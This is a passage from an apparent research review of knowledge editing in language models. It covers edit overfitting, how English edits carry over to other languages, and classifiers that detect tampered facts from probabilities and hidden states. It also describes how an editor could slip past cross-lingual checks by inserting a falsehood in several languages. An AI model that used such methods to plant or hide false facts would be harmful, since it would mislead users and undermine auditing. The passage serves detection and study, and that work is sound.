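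Unedited models repeat names they have just read. Unedited Llama 2 gave the new object a probability of 1.18 per cent on a question about another subject, and 16.42 per cent when a sentence stating the false fact came before the question. This is another reason to ask each question in a new conversation.

### Editors that suppress the repetition

The remedy in the first EVOKE table, Learn the Inference (LTI), changes the search for the value vector. It uses the unedited model as a guide, with a sentence such as "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" placed before the prompt. The search then minimises

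L = λL₁ + βL₂ + αL₃,

where λ, β and α are fixed weights. L₁ measures how far the subject's hidden state at a later layer differs from the guide's, and L₂ how far the next-token probabilities differ. L₃ is the usual −log P(new object). Without L₂, the method did about as badly as plain ROME. This suggests that the unchecked push for a high probability, which also makes edits so confident, causes much of the overfitting.

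With LTI, the new object's probability on other questions about the subject fell from 54.15 to 10.18 per cent for ROME in GPT-J, which is still 16 times the unedited level. The edits worked as well as before on the direct question, and the paraphrase score fell only from 99.3 to 96.3 per cent. Among simpler measures, adding true facts about the subject to the search reduced overfitting in MEMIT, while adding paraphrases made it worse. Inserting many facts in one batch made little difference, so a large batch wouldn't hide the repetition of the new object across answers.

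Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, attack the same fault without changing the original weights. They generate pairs of statements that differ only in whether they name the old or the new object, and use the model's hidden states on them to calculate a direction r for the edit. While the model runs, a classifier decides whether the current text concerns the edited fact. If so, REACT adds a multiple of r, with a positive or negative sign, to the hidden state h:

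h′ = h + α · sign(hᵀr) · r,

where α is a learned number that sets the size of the change. Otherwise it leaves the state alone.

Their tests show that overfitting persists in newer models. With MEMIT, the new object's average probability on other questions about the subject was 60.3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 42.7 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. With REACT, it was 0 in both. On multi-hop questions in Llama, it was 20.6 per cent with MEMIT and 1.0 per cent with REACT. They don't report scores for the unedited models, which may not be close to zero, because GRACE scored 13.4 per cent on the questions about the subject in Llama even though it also leaves the weights unchanged and hardly affects answers even to rewordings of the edited prompt.

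REACT may leave traces of its own. On those same questions, the correct answer had an average probability of 30.0 per cent after a REACT edit, compared with 56.1 per cent after a GRACE edit. Zhong, Liu and colleagues attribute REACT's moderate probabilities to deliberate caution, but damage to the model's knowledge of the subject would look the same. REACT also adds about a billion parameters to Llama, which anyone with a copy of the model could notice but the user of a chat product could not.

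### What a detector would need

Published work on detection uses signals other than answers to related questions. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses hidden states and output probabilities to classify facts as edited or unedited. A detector based on answers would need to ask the edited model the same questions about unedited facts, and ask the original model about all the facts. The unedited facts should match the edited ones in how popular their subjects are and how reliably the model recalls them, since popular subjects are harder to edit consistently. Whoever writes the questions shouldn't know which facts are edited, or the questions may favour the inserted answers.

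Some of the edits should also insert true facts. Editing overfit appears to come from how the methods insert a fact, not from the fact being false, so a detector that looks for repeated answers would probably flag accurate corrections too.

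## Does asking in another language expose an edit?

Asking in another language can expose an edit, but only in some languages, and the method raises many false alarms. In most tests, an edit made in English carries over to German or Spanish much better than to Hindi or Chinese. But unedited models also give different answers in different languages, especially in the languages that an English edit is least likely to reach.

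### An early test in five languages

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) knew of no earlier work on how an edit affects answers in other languages when they wrote *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. They used ROME to change Steve Jobs's employer from Apple to Microsoft in BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters. They made the edit in English, then asked who employed him in five languages. The second and third columns show Microsoft's share of the probability the model gave the two companies combined, and the others show the probabilities themselves, all as percentages.

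| Language | Microsoft's share, before | Microsoft's share, after | Apple, before | Apple, after | Microsoft, before | Microsoft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 63 | 39 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Spanish | 7 | 66 | 59 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Vietnamese | 9 | 60 | 53 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Hungarian | 18 | 25 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Greek | 1 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |

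In English, "Microsoft" became less likely after the edit, and its share rose only because the probability of "Apple" fell much further. More than 99 per cent of the probability went to other words. The edit therefore passed the usual efficacy test, which compares the new object with the old one, without making "Microsoft" a likely answer. The shares suggest that the falsehood carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese but not to Hungarian or Greek, but a higher share does not necessarily mean that "Microsoft" became more likely.

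The edit also reduced Apple's probability in Greek to less than a tenth of its earlier value. Qi and colleagues chose names that are spelled identically in all five languages, so the key vectors were probably more alike than they would be for a name written in each language's own script.

The gap between languages varied with the question. With the wording "Steve Jobs worked for", Microsoft's share was 81 per cent in English and 9 per cent in Greek. After an edit that made the Sandy Bridge processor a product of Samsung instead of Intel, Samsung's share was 60 per cent in English and 45 per cent in Greek. Qi and colleagues tested six questions and concluded that an edit carries over to languages whose answers already tended to agree with the English ones.

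### Efficacy in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese

Verma and colleagues ran a larger test on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with translated versions of CounterFact and zsRE. The table shows the results for Llama after English edits on CounterFact. Efficacy again compares only the new object and the old one. The last two columns show how many times the edit multiplied the ratio of the new object's probability to the old one's, calculated from the average change in the ratio's logarithm.

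| Language of the question | Efficacy, AlphaEdit | Efficacy, ROME | Change in ratio, AlphaEdit | Change in ratio, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0 | 50.8 | × 2,600 | × 1.3 |
| German | 89.6 | 72.6 | × 100 | × 1.5 |
| Hindi | 58.7 | 49.6 | × 1.3 | × 0.98 |
| Urdu | 54.1 | 46.7 | × 1.2 | × 0.97 |
| Chinese | 57.9 | 33.6 | × 1.2 | × 0.82 |

It is unlikely that more than half of AlphaEdit's edits carried over to Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, even though its efficacy scores in those languages are above 50 per cent. In Hindi, the typical edit multiplied the ratio of the new object's probability to the old one's by only 1.3, compared with 2,600 in English. Without any edit, a model with no information about a fact in Hindi will rank the new object above the old one about half the time, so the Hindi score of 58.7 per cent is probably close to the score before editing. Verma and colleagues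 don't give that earlier score, and an average could also hide large changes in both directions.

A tester who asks in Hindi will therefore usually get the same answer as before the edit. But if the model already ranked the false object above the true one in about half of the Hindi questions, that answer is often wrong too.

ROME's efficacy is higher in German than in English, which looks odd because the edit was made in English. The small changes in the ratio suggest that ROME hardly worked in either language here, although it succeeded almost every time in GPT-2 XL. The model's confidence in the old object was probably lower in German before the edit, so a smaller change could make the new object more likely than the old one. MEMIT did worse still, with an efficacy of 5.2 per cent in English. We can learn little from either result about how a successful edit behaves in another language.

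In Gemma, edits made in English can carry over to very different languages. After AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, the ratio rose by a factor of about 5,700 in Hindi and 430 in Chinese, so asking the same questions in Hindi would probably have exposed few of the edits. On zsRE, AlphaEdit failed in Gemma even in English.

### What reaches the other language

Verma and colleagues explain the poor transfer with the algebra of the update. When someone asks about the subject in another language, the edited matrix receives a different key vector, k₂. As with any other key, the output moves by αr₁, where r₁ is the residual of the English edit and α is the match between k₂ and the English key. They compare this with r₂, the residual that the editor would have computed by making the same edit in the other language. The gap between the two is

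g = r₂ − αr₁.

Part of r₂ points in the same direction as r₁, and the rest is at right angles to it. If γr₁ is the first part and r₂⊥ the second, then

‖g‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The first term is small if the right amount of the edit gets through. The second doesn't depend on α, so no match between the keys can reduce it.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows the size of each term. Its English key was (1, 0) and its residual was (−1, 2), with W and C both equal to the identity. Suppose the same subject has the key (0.2, 1) in German, which makes α equal to 0.2, and that a German edit would have needed the residual (1.3, 1.9). This residual is 0.5 times (−1, 2) plus 0.9 times (2, 1), where (2, 1) is perpendicular to (−1, 2) and has the same length.

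The English edit moves the German output by only (−0.2, 0.4), which leaves a gap of (1.5, 1.5). The squared length of the gap is 4.5, or 0.90 times that of the English residual. The first term contributes 0.09 of this ratio and the second 0.81. Even if α rose to the ideal value of 0.5, nine tenths of the squared length would remain.

These invented numbers are close to the real averages for German. The next table gives the averages for the edits Verma and colleagues made with ROME at layer 20 of Llama.

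| Language | α | γ | Length of r₂⊥ relative to r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The match between the keys peaks at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German but stays below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. In batch editing, the keys of other facts in the batch also overlap with k₂. With MEMIT, this overlap was 4 to 5 times as large as the overlap with the right fact for German, and 8 to 20 times as large for Hindi and Urdu. Any effect of the edits on a Hindi question may therefore come mostly from edits to other subjects.

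### Is the direction really the main obstacle?

The match between the keys can explain why edits carry over to German so much better than to Hindi, since it is about eight times as large for German as for Hindi. Verma and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the part at right angles, which makes up most of the gap. But that part is about equally long in all four languages, so it can't explain the difference between German and Hindi.

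Their comparison within English raises the same doubt. For 21 facts, they computed the residual that an edit would need for a paraphrase of the English prompt. The part of it at right angles to the original residual was still 0.72 times as long as the original, compared with 0.83 for German and 0.94 for Hindi. Yet English edits usually still work when the prompt is paraphrased. One possible reason is that many different vectors can make a model give the new object, and the search finds only one of them. An English edit could then work in German without moving the output in the direction a German edit would. The size of the gap was also a poor predictor of how much worse an English edit did than one made in the other language, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22.

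Another experiment supports their view better. They fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 of Llama to make the hidden states for the same subject more alike across languages, then repeated the ROME edits. For Hindi, α rose from 0.03 to 0.62, but efficacy rose only from 49.6 to 50.2 per cent. For German, α rose from 0.21 to 0.86, but efficacy fell from 72.6 to 61.2 per cent. Efficacy rose by about 13 points for Urdu and about 6 for Chinese. Matching keys are therefore not enough by themselves. However, the original ROME edits barely worked in English, so better keys had little to transfer to other languages.

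The choice of layer doesn't seem to cause the mismatch. Verma and colleagues picked the best of seven layers for each of 82 facts in each language, using information that an editor working only in English wouldn't have. The part at right angles was still 0.77 to 0.80 times as long as the English residual.

They also tried to predict another language's residual from the English one, but could explain at most 3.6 per cent of its variance at the edited layer. Someone inserting the same falsehood in several languages therefore can't easily calculate the other edits from the English residual alone. The obvious alternative is to repeat the search in each language.

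### Shared script and shared words

The match between keys is lowest for Hindi and Urdu. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the two languages' grammatical distance from English. But of the four languages, only German uses the Latin alphabet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of grammar from that of script.

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested more combinations. They built a dataset of about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and edited several models with about 7 billion parameters, choosing 500 facts that the model already knew in each language. Among edits that worked in the original language, they counted how often the false answer also appeared in the others. Edits carried over best between languages with the same script, such as English, French, Italian and Spanish, or Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian. MEMIT, ROME and fine-tuning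 gave similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.87 between methods.

The usual explanation is that languages with the same script share many tokens. If English and Spanish both write "Steve Jobs" with the same tokens, the model starts from the same input and is more likely to produce similar keys. A name written in Chinese characters has entirely different tokens, so the early layers would have to turn both versions of the name into similar representations before the edited layer.

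Results from Indian languages support this only in part. Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand each other in everyday conversation, but Hindi is written in the Devanagari script and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script. Verma and colleagues found that ROME edits made in Hindi doubled the ratio of new to old object in Hindi but raised it by only 7 per cent in Urdu. Edits made in Urdu tripled the ratio in Urdu and raised it by 8 per cent in Hindi. But with AlphaEdit, Hindi edits roughly doubled the ratio in both languages, so these edits carried over to Urdu despite the different script.

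Ifergan and colleagues also found that edits transferred relatively well between Hindi and Bengali in the two models that handled those languages well. They group both languages under Devanagari, but Bengali has its own script. In BLOOM, 28 per cent of edits carried over from Italian to Hindi, which use different scripts and are not closely related. Script therefore helps predict which languages an edit won't carry over to, but not reliably.

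### Separate edits in Chinese and English

A benchmark translated from English into Chinese may include subjects that a model doesn't know about in Chinese. CounterFact, for example, is full of people and places that are obscure outside the English-speaking world. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) avoided this problem in *CLM-Bench* by starting from Chinese. They used a language model to write 1,010 facts in areas such as Chinese literature and history, checked them by hand and paired them with English versions. One edit changes the main economic form of medieval Europe to industrial manufacturing.

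The table shows the percentage of answer tokens that matched the false answer after 1,000 edits in Llama 3 8B. In the last row for each method, the editor inserted every fact in both languages.

| Method and language of the edit | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT, English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| MEMIT, both | 63.2 | 72.7 |
| PMET, Chinese | 41.8 | 19.5 |
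| PMET, English | 43.2 | 19.6 |
| PMET, both | 43.2 | 19.9 |

The MEMIT edits may not have carried over between English and Chinese in either direction, even though the second row shows a score of 44 per cent in Chinese after an English edit. Hu and colleagues give no scores for the unedited model, but PMET's scores hardly depend on the language of the edit. This suggests that PMET barely changed the answers and that an unedited model would score about 43 per cent in Chinese and 19 per cent in English. Partial matches between tokens could produce such scores.

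Hu and colleagues then compared the update matrices that MEMIT computed for the two languages at one layer. They treated each matrix as one long vector and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was between 0.03 and 0.04, which they interpret as a sign that the model stores Chinese and English knowledge in separate places.

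A low similarity between updates is weaker evidence of separate storage than it seems, because different keys are enough to make the updates nearly unrelated even if the facts are stored together further along in the network. For rank-one updates r₁u₁ᵀ and r₂u₂ᵀ, the similarity of the matrices is the similarity of the residuals r₁ and r₂ multiplied by that of the vectors u₁ and u₂, which depend on the keys. If the residuals had a similarity of 0.3 and the vectors had a similarity of 0.1, the matrices would have a similarity of only 0.03. It would be useful to compare this value with the similarity between the updates for two unrelated facts in the same language.

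Editing both languages at once produced almost exactly the sum of the two separate updates, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. The joint edit worked about as well in each language as a separate edit and had little additional effect on answers to unrelated questions. Because the two edits are independent, an editor can also insert different false answers in Chinese and English.

MEMIT inserted facts more successfully in some models than in others. In Mistral 7B, Chinese edits produced the false answer for only 7 per cent of tokens in Chinese, so inserting a false fact in a model's weaker language may fail altogether.

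### How often do unedited models disagree?

Ifergan and colleagues tested four unedited models with 7 billion parameters in 13 languages. The models knew 42.5 per cent of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6 per cent in their best language and 11.8 per cent in an average one. Most facts that a model knew in some language were therefore missing in most of the others.

The order of the languages also matters. If a model answered a question correctly in a Cyrillic-script language, it had a 40 to 60 per cent chance of doing so in a Latin-script language. In the other direction, the chance was only 10 to 20 per cent. A tester who takes facts that a model gets right in English and asks about them in Russian would therefore expect it to fail on most of them, even if it is unedited.

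Knowledge is only part of the question, since a model can also give the same wrong answer in two languages. Qi and colleagues measured agreement whether or not the answers were right. For each question, the model ranks about ten possible answers in both languages. Their score compares the sets of top answers:

agreement = Σ wⱼP(j),

where P(j) is the share of the first j answers that both lists contain, and the weights wⱼ add up to one and shrink by a factor of e with each step down the list. Take their example of the original language of *The Godfather*, with three candidates. If the English list is Italian, English, Russian and the Spanish list is Italian, Russian, English, the shares are 1, ½ and 1. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score is 0.88.

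Across all pairs of 17 languages, the average agreement score was 25 per cent for BLOOM-3b and 32 per cent for each of two other multilingual models. Two random orderings of ten candidates would score about 16 per cent. BLOOM's agreement was 52 per cent between English and Spanish, which counts as high, and 24 per cent between English and Greek. In the Steve Jobs example, the languages that an English edit did not carry over to were therefore ones in which the model already disagreed with English. In Hungarian, BLOOM-3b chose the right answer for only 16 per cent of questions, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

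A model's answers can differ even between closely related languages. Russian and Ukrainian had the highest agreement of any pair in BLOOM-3b, but when asked where David Cameron worked, its answer was London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian. Across 53 languages and three models, agreement correlated more strongly with how many word pieces two languages shared (0.69 to 0.74) than with how closely they were related (0.28 to 0.40).

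These models are small by current standards, and more capable ones may agree more often. Size alone had little effect, however. Average agreement rose only from 23 per cent in the smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, to 26 per cent in one with 7.1 billion.

### Disagreement as a sign of tampering

Qi, Ifergan, Hu, Verma and their colleagues studied how edits spread, but none of their experiments measures how well disagreement between languages detects an edit. Ifergan and colleagues' results for BLOOM allow a rough estimate. When BLOOM answered correctly in one language, it also answered correctly in a language with a different script 36 per cent of the time on average. A false answer inserted in one language appeared in the other 8.4 per cent of the time. Asking in the second language would therefore fail to confirm about 92 per cent of edited answers and 64 per cent of unedited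 ones.

Suppose an editor has changed 10 of 1,000 facts stored in a model. The test would flag about 9 of the edited facts and about 630 of the unedited ones. Only 1.4 per cent of the flagged facts would be edited, hardly more than the 1 per cent expected from picking facts at random. This estimate combines averages over many language pairs, so a well-chosen pair could do better.

The best choice would be two languages in which the model answers the same factual questions correctly but which don't share edits. Such pairs may exist, because answers can agree across languages even when few edits carry over. In most of the models that Ifergan and colleagues tested, this happened with Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, whose answers agreed relatively often. They also found that answers agreed more between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages than among Cyrillic-script languages, although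 edits carried over more easily within the Cyrillic group.

A model is more likely to know a famous fact in many languages, so if it names Paris in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi but Rome in English, that would be much more suspicious than a disagreement about the headquarters of Gazi University. But famous facts are also the easiest for a user to check elsewhere.

Asking in many languages could tell a tester more than asking in two. If the model doesn't know a fact outside English, its wrong answers in other languages should vary. If someone edited the fact in English, the model might give the new object in English and closely related languages but still give the old one in several languages with other scripts. This pattern would also suggest which answer is the old one, which a disagreement between two languages can't do. It wouldn't prove that someone inserted a false fact, because a model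 could also learn different answers from texts in different languages, for example about a disputed border or invention. An honest correction made only in English would produce the same pattern, and Verma and colleagues warn that such corrections can leave speakers of other languages with the outdated answer.

An editor who expects this test can insert the falsehood in several languages. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3, editing both Chinese and English produced the false answer in each language about as often as editing that language alone, so comparing the two would have revealed much less. The editor would need to repeat the edit for every language a tester might try, although an edit in one language may also change answers in others with the same script. A tester could choose a less common language, but the model is less likely to have known the fact in that language before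 the edit.

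## Do probabilities and hidden states show which facts were edited?

Probabilities and hidden states reveal many edits, especially those made with ROME, which makes a model give its answer an unusually high probability. When half the facts in a test are edited, a simple classifier can pick out ROME edits with few mistakes. It makes more mistakes with MEMIT, and more still with meta-learning editors such as MEND. But in a model with only a few edits, even the best published detector would flag far more unedited facts than edited ones. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now old.

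### The main detection experiment

*Has this Fact been Edited?*, by Paul Youssef and colleagues, introduced DEED, the task of detecting knowledge edits. A classifier receives numbers from inside an edited model as the model answers a factual prompt, and must decide whether the answer comes from the original training or a later edit.

The experiments covered 16 settings, which combined two models (GPT-J and GPT-2 XL), two datasets (zsRE and CounterFact) and four editors (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN). Each setting started with 1,000 facts to edit. ROME and MEND made one edit at a time, while MEMIT and MALMEN inserted all 1,000 facts at once. An edit counted as successful if the new object was the model's top answer to a reworded prompt. Only successful edits were kept, which left between 127 and 878 edited facts per setting. The classifier also saw only reworded prompts, because an examiner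 wouldn't know the editor's exact wording.

The classifier used the hidden state after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It was of a type called AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree compares a few of the numbers with thresholds. After each one, the method gives more weight to the examples that the tree got wrong, so that the next tree concentrates on them. In the final vote, a tree with a weighted error rate of ε counts for

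ln((1 − ε)/ε).

A tree that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has a vote of 2.2, and one that is wrong 40 per cent of the time has a vote of 0.4.

Youssef and colleagues trained the classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts in every setting and tested it on other facts, again half of them edited. Precision is the share of flagged facts that really were edited, and recall is the share of edited facts that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

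F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives the F1 scores in per cent.

| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

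The control used the same two groups of facts, but the classifier's inputs came from the model before any edit. The classifier did no better than chance, so the high scores in the other rows don't come from a difference between the facts chosen for editing and the rest.

However, a detector could get a better F1 score than a coin toss by flagging every fact as edited. Its precision would be 50 per cent, its recall 100 per cent and its F1 score 66.7. On CounterFact, the F1 scores for MEND and MALMEN are below 66.7 or barely above it.

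### Why confidence gives edits away

ROME's edits are detectable mostly because the model is overconfident in them, which results from ROME's search for the value vector. Youssef and colleagues plotted GPT-J's highest next-token probabilities for edited and unedited CounterFact facts. Before editing, the distributions for the two groups were almost identical. ROME and MEND raised the probabilities for edited facts the most, followed by MEMIT and MALMEN. MEND also raised them for unedited facts, which makes its edits harder to detect.

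Youssef and colleagues also trained the classifier on each kind of information separately. These are the F1 scores for GPT-J.

| Editor | zsRE, hidden state | zsRE, probabilities | CounterFact, hidden state | CounterFact, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.8 | 96.4 | 86.0 | 89.2 |
| MEMIT | 80.2 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 75.6 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 81.9 | 59.4 | 76.5 |
| MALMEN | 49.7 | 74.0 | 57.1 | 65.2 |

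The probabilities did about as well as the hidden states for ROME and clearly better for the other three editors. Using both sometimes lowered the score, as with MEND on CounterFact, where it fell from 76.5 with probabilities alone to 59.4. This may be because a hidden state has thousands of components, and with only 126 training examples, some of them will match the labels by chance.

MEND's score of 76.5 makes the classifier look more accurate than it was. The classifier caught 96.1 per cent of the edited facts, but its precision of only 63.5 per cent means it also flagged about 55 per cent of the unedited ones.

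For ROME, the classifier reached an F1 score of 94.5 on zsRE in GPT-J after training on the probabilities alone from just ten examples, and 300 examples raised it only to 96.2. Using only the top ten probabilities instead of all 1,000 changed the scores for ROME and MEMIT by less than five points.

Some commercial interfaces return that many probabilities. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI and DeepSeek as returning the top 20 and Claude as returning none. Customers would still need a trained classifier, and training one requires known edits in the same model or a closely related one, which customers of a closed model usually can't make.

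To find which layers carry the signal, Youssef and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only hidden states, on each layer of models edited with ROME or MEMIT. In GPT-J, where ROME had changed layer 7, the probe's score began to rise at layer 7 or 8, kept rising through later layers, and fell slightly at the very end. On CounterFact, the second-to-last layer gave an F1 score of 90 per cent for ROME and 72 for MEMIT, compared with 85 and 67 for the last layer. The main experiment used the last layer, so it probably underestimates how well edits can be detected from hidden states. Youssef and colleagues suggest that these edits cause the model's answer to become fixed at an earlier layer than usual, which tends to go with a high final probability.

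### Confident true facts

Models also give confident answers about many unedited facts, and the main experiment may not properly test whether a classifier can tell these from edited ones. Youssef and colleagues kept only edits that the model reproduced, but describe no such filter for the unedited facts. Before editing, GPT-J scored only about 28 per cent on the zsRE questions, so the unedited group probably contained many questions that it couldn't answer. A classifier could therefore do well just by separating high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. A harder test would compare edited facts with true ones that the model gets right with high confidence, such as the capital of France.

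They came closest with a test in which every edited fact had an unedited partner with the same object. For example, the classifier might have to distinguish an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin from the true statement that Marlene Dietrich was born there. For MEMIT in GPT-J, the F1 score fell from 77.9 to 72.8 per cent on CounterFact and from 88.7 to 71.3 per cent on zsRE. On zsRE, recall stayed at about 90 per cent, so the whole drop came from unedited facts wrongly flagged as edited. The scores imply that this happened to about 64 per cent of the unedited facts, up from 13 per cent in the main test.

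### Does the classifier work on another model?

An examiner with a suspect model doesn't normally know any of its edits, so he has no examples for training the classifier. If the suspect is a modified version of a published model, he can make his own edits in the published model and train the classifier on those. Youssef and colleagues tested this approach on versions of both models that other developers had trained further to follow instructions. For ROME on zsRE, the F1 score was 95.0 per cent in the tuned GPT-2 XL and 91.1 per cent in GPT-JT, the tuned GPT-J. They conclude that the classifier works about as well on a tuned model as on the model it was trained on.

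In GPT-JT, precision fell from 98.6 to 87.1 per cent, a large change that the F1 score obscures. The share of unedited facts wrongly flagged therefore rose from 1.4 to 14 per cent. With probabilities alone, the classifier wrongly flagged about half of the unedited facts in the tuned GPT-2 XL. Further training can change a model's confidence in all its outputs, so a threshold that worked for the original may be too low for the tuned version. Hidden states alone transferred better to the tuned GPT-2 XL, with an F1 score of 95.4.

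A stricter test changed both the model and the dataset. Scores ranged from 82.7 to 90.8 per cent for ROME and from 70.4 to 76.8 per cent for MEMIT. For MALMEN, a classifier trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact scored 25.9 per cent in GPT-JT and 6.8 per cent in the tuned GPT-2 XL. MALMEN's traces therefore seem to depend on the facts it inserts.

### Ten edits among 10,000 facts

In all these tests, half of the facts were edited. In a real model the base rate, the share of facts that someone has edited, could be tiny. What matters then is the false alarm rate F, the share of unedited facts that the classifier flags. With equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, precision P equals R/(R + F), where R is recall, so

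F = R(1 − P)/P.

The best result was for ROME on zsRE in GPT-J, with precision of 98.6 per cent and recall of 97.4 per cent. The false-positive rate, F, is therefore 0.974 × 0.014/0.986, or about 1.4 per cent, which means that about 11 of the 813 unedited facts in the test were wrongly classified as edited.

Suppose an examiner checks 10,000 facts, ten of them edited. On average, the classifier should flag 9.7 of the edited facts and about 140 of the 9,990 unedited ones, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged facts would be edited. The table repeats the calculation for other results in GPT-J. The third row uses the classifier trained on GPT-J and tested on GPT-JT.

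| Editor and test | False alarm rate (%) | Edited facts flagged, of 10 | Unedited facts flagged, of 9,990 | Flagged facts that are edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, zsRE | 1.4 | 9.7 | 140 | 6.6 |
| ROME, CounterFact | 8.7 | 9.0 | 870 | 1.0 |
| ROME, zsRE, GPT-JT | 14.1 | 9.6 | 1,410 | 0.7 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 12.6 | 9.0 | 1,260 | 0.7 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 20.4 | 7.7 | 2,040 | 0.4 |

The CounterFact rows are the better guide to planted falsehoods, and in those rows at least 99 in 100 flagged facts would be false alarms. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Measuring a rate that low would take thousands of unedited test facts, because 813 would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

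The detector could still save work. In the first row, the examiner would have to look up about 150 facts in a reference work instead of 10,000, and would probably find nearly all of the edits. The detector's flags would also be much more reliable on a shortlist. If ten of 100 suspicious facts had been edited, about 89 per cent of the facts it flagged would be edits.

False alarms do more harm if someone acts on the flags without checking them. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to undo chosen edits while keeping the others. It assumes that an existing detector has already found the edited facts. With so few edits among so many candidates, most of the facts flagged for reversal would never have been edited.

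### Newer models and other kinds of edit

Li and colleagues tested newer models and tried the harder task of identifying the kind of edit. Their classifiers chose among six labels: a factual update, misinformation, offensive content, bias, harmful advice or no edit. The data consisted of 1,432 questions, 275 of them unedited. For the other questions, Li and colleagues used three editors, FT-M (a form of fine-tuning), GRACE and UnKE, to insert answers into Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-2 XL. They left out editors such as ROME that need a named subject, because many of the questions don't have one.

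The average F1 score was 74.5 per cent. Logistic regression on the last hidden state, the best method for models with accessible internals, scored between 77 and 85 per cent. For closed models, Li and colleagues used BERT, a small language model, to classify the question and answer together. Some versions also used the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Unedited facts were the hardest to label correctly. In the best version for closed models, adding probabilities cut the average number of edited facts labelled as unedited from 34 to 13, but raised the number of unedited facts labelled as edited from 24 to 31, out of about 83.

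These scores may have little to do with editing. UnKE failed almost completely in GPT-2 XL, which gave the new answer to 1.4 per cent of questions both before and after the edits, yet logistic regression scored 80.9 per cent on that model. Li and colleagues conclude that even failed edits leave traces. But the classifier could also have separated the questions by topic, since a question about tax fraud differs from one about a politician's career even in an unedited model.

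The paper's tests on unedited models support the second explanation. The classifiers should have labelled every answer as unedited, but the F1 score was below 8 per cent in 20 of 24 tests. If the published scores are averages over the labels, as their pattern suggests, the classifiers labelled more than 70 per cent of the answers as edited in each of those 20 tests. Users would therefore get false warnings of bias or misinformation edits about unedited models.

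The same problem affects the evidence on whether classifiers can detect edits when the editor is unknown. Youssef and colleagues assumed that the examiner knows which editor to look for, and left classifiers that work across editors to future research. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on one editor and tested them on another, and the classifiers kept more than 60 per cent of their performance in 111 of 144 comparisons. If the classifiers were partly recognising topics, some of that performance would not come from detecting edits.

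Newer work has added little to the detection tests for ROME and MEMIT. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a small classifier detected edits from both methods with high accuracy, but the published plot is for GPT-2 XL. Output probabilities alone were enough to detect false facts placed in the prompt instead of the weights. The paper still concludes that detection doesn't generalise well enough.

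It is also uncertain whether the confidence signal is as strong in newer models. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared the average probability of the old object before an edit with that of the new object afterwards. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, the figures were 4.5 and 86.6 per cent. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, they were about 0.002 and 0.02 per cent. Both Llama 3.2 figures are too low for a normal answer, so the measurement may have missed the tokens that the model uses. Gupta and colleagues found a large difference in Llama 3 8B, so a detector might work in that model too.

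### The examiner has to ask about the right fact

A classifier of this kind can only detect edits to facts that an examiner thinks to test. As *Position* (2025) points out, published detectors require both a training set and a list of inputs to check. If an edit changes the location a model gives for Gazi University's headquarters and nobody asks about it, the classifier will miss the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) instead tries to recover the edited object from the weights, without a list of candidate facts.

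A positive result from the classifier also doesn't mean that the answer is false. The classifier did best on zsRE, where most of the inserted answers are true. Probes that try to separate true statements from false ones are a different tool.

### Traces of the old object

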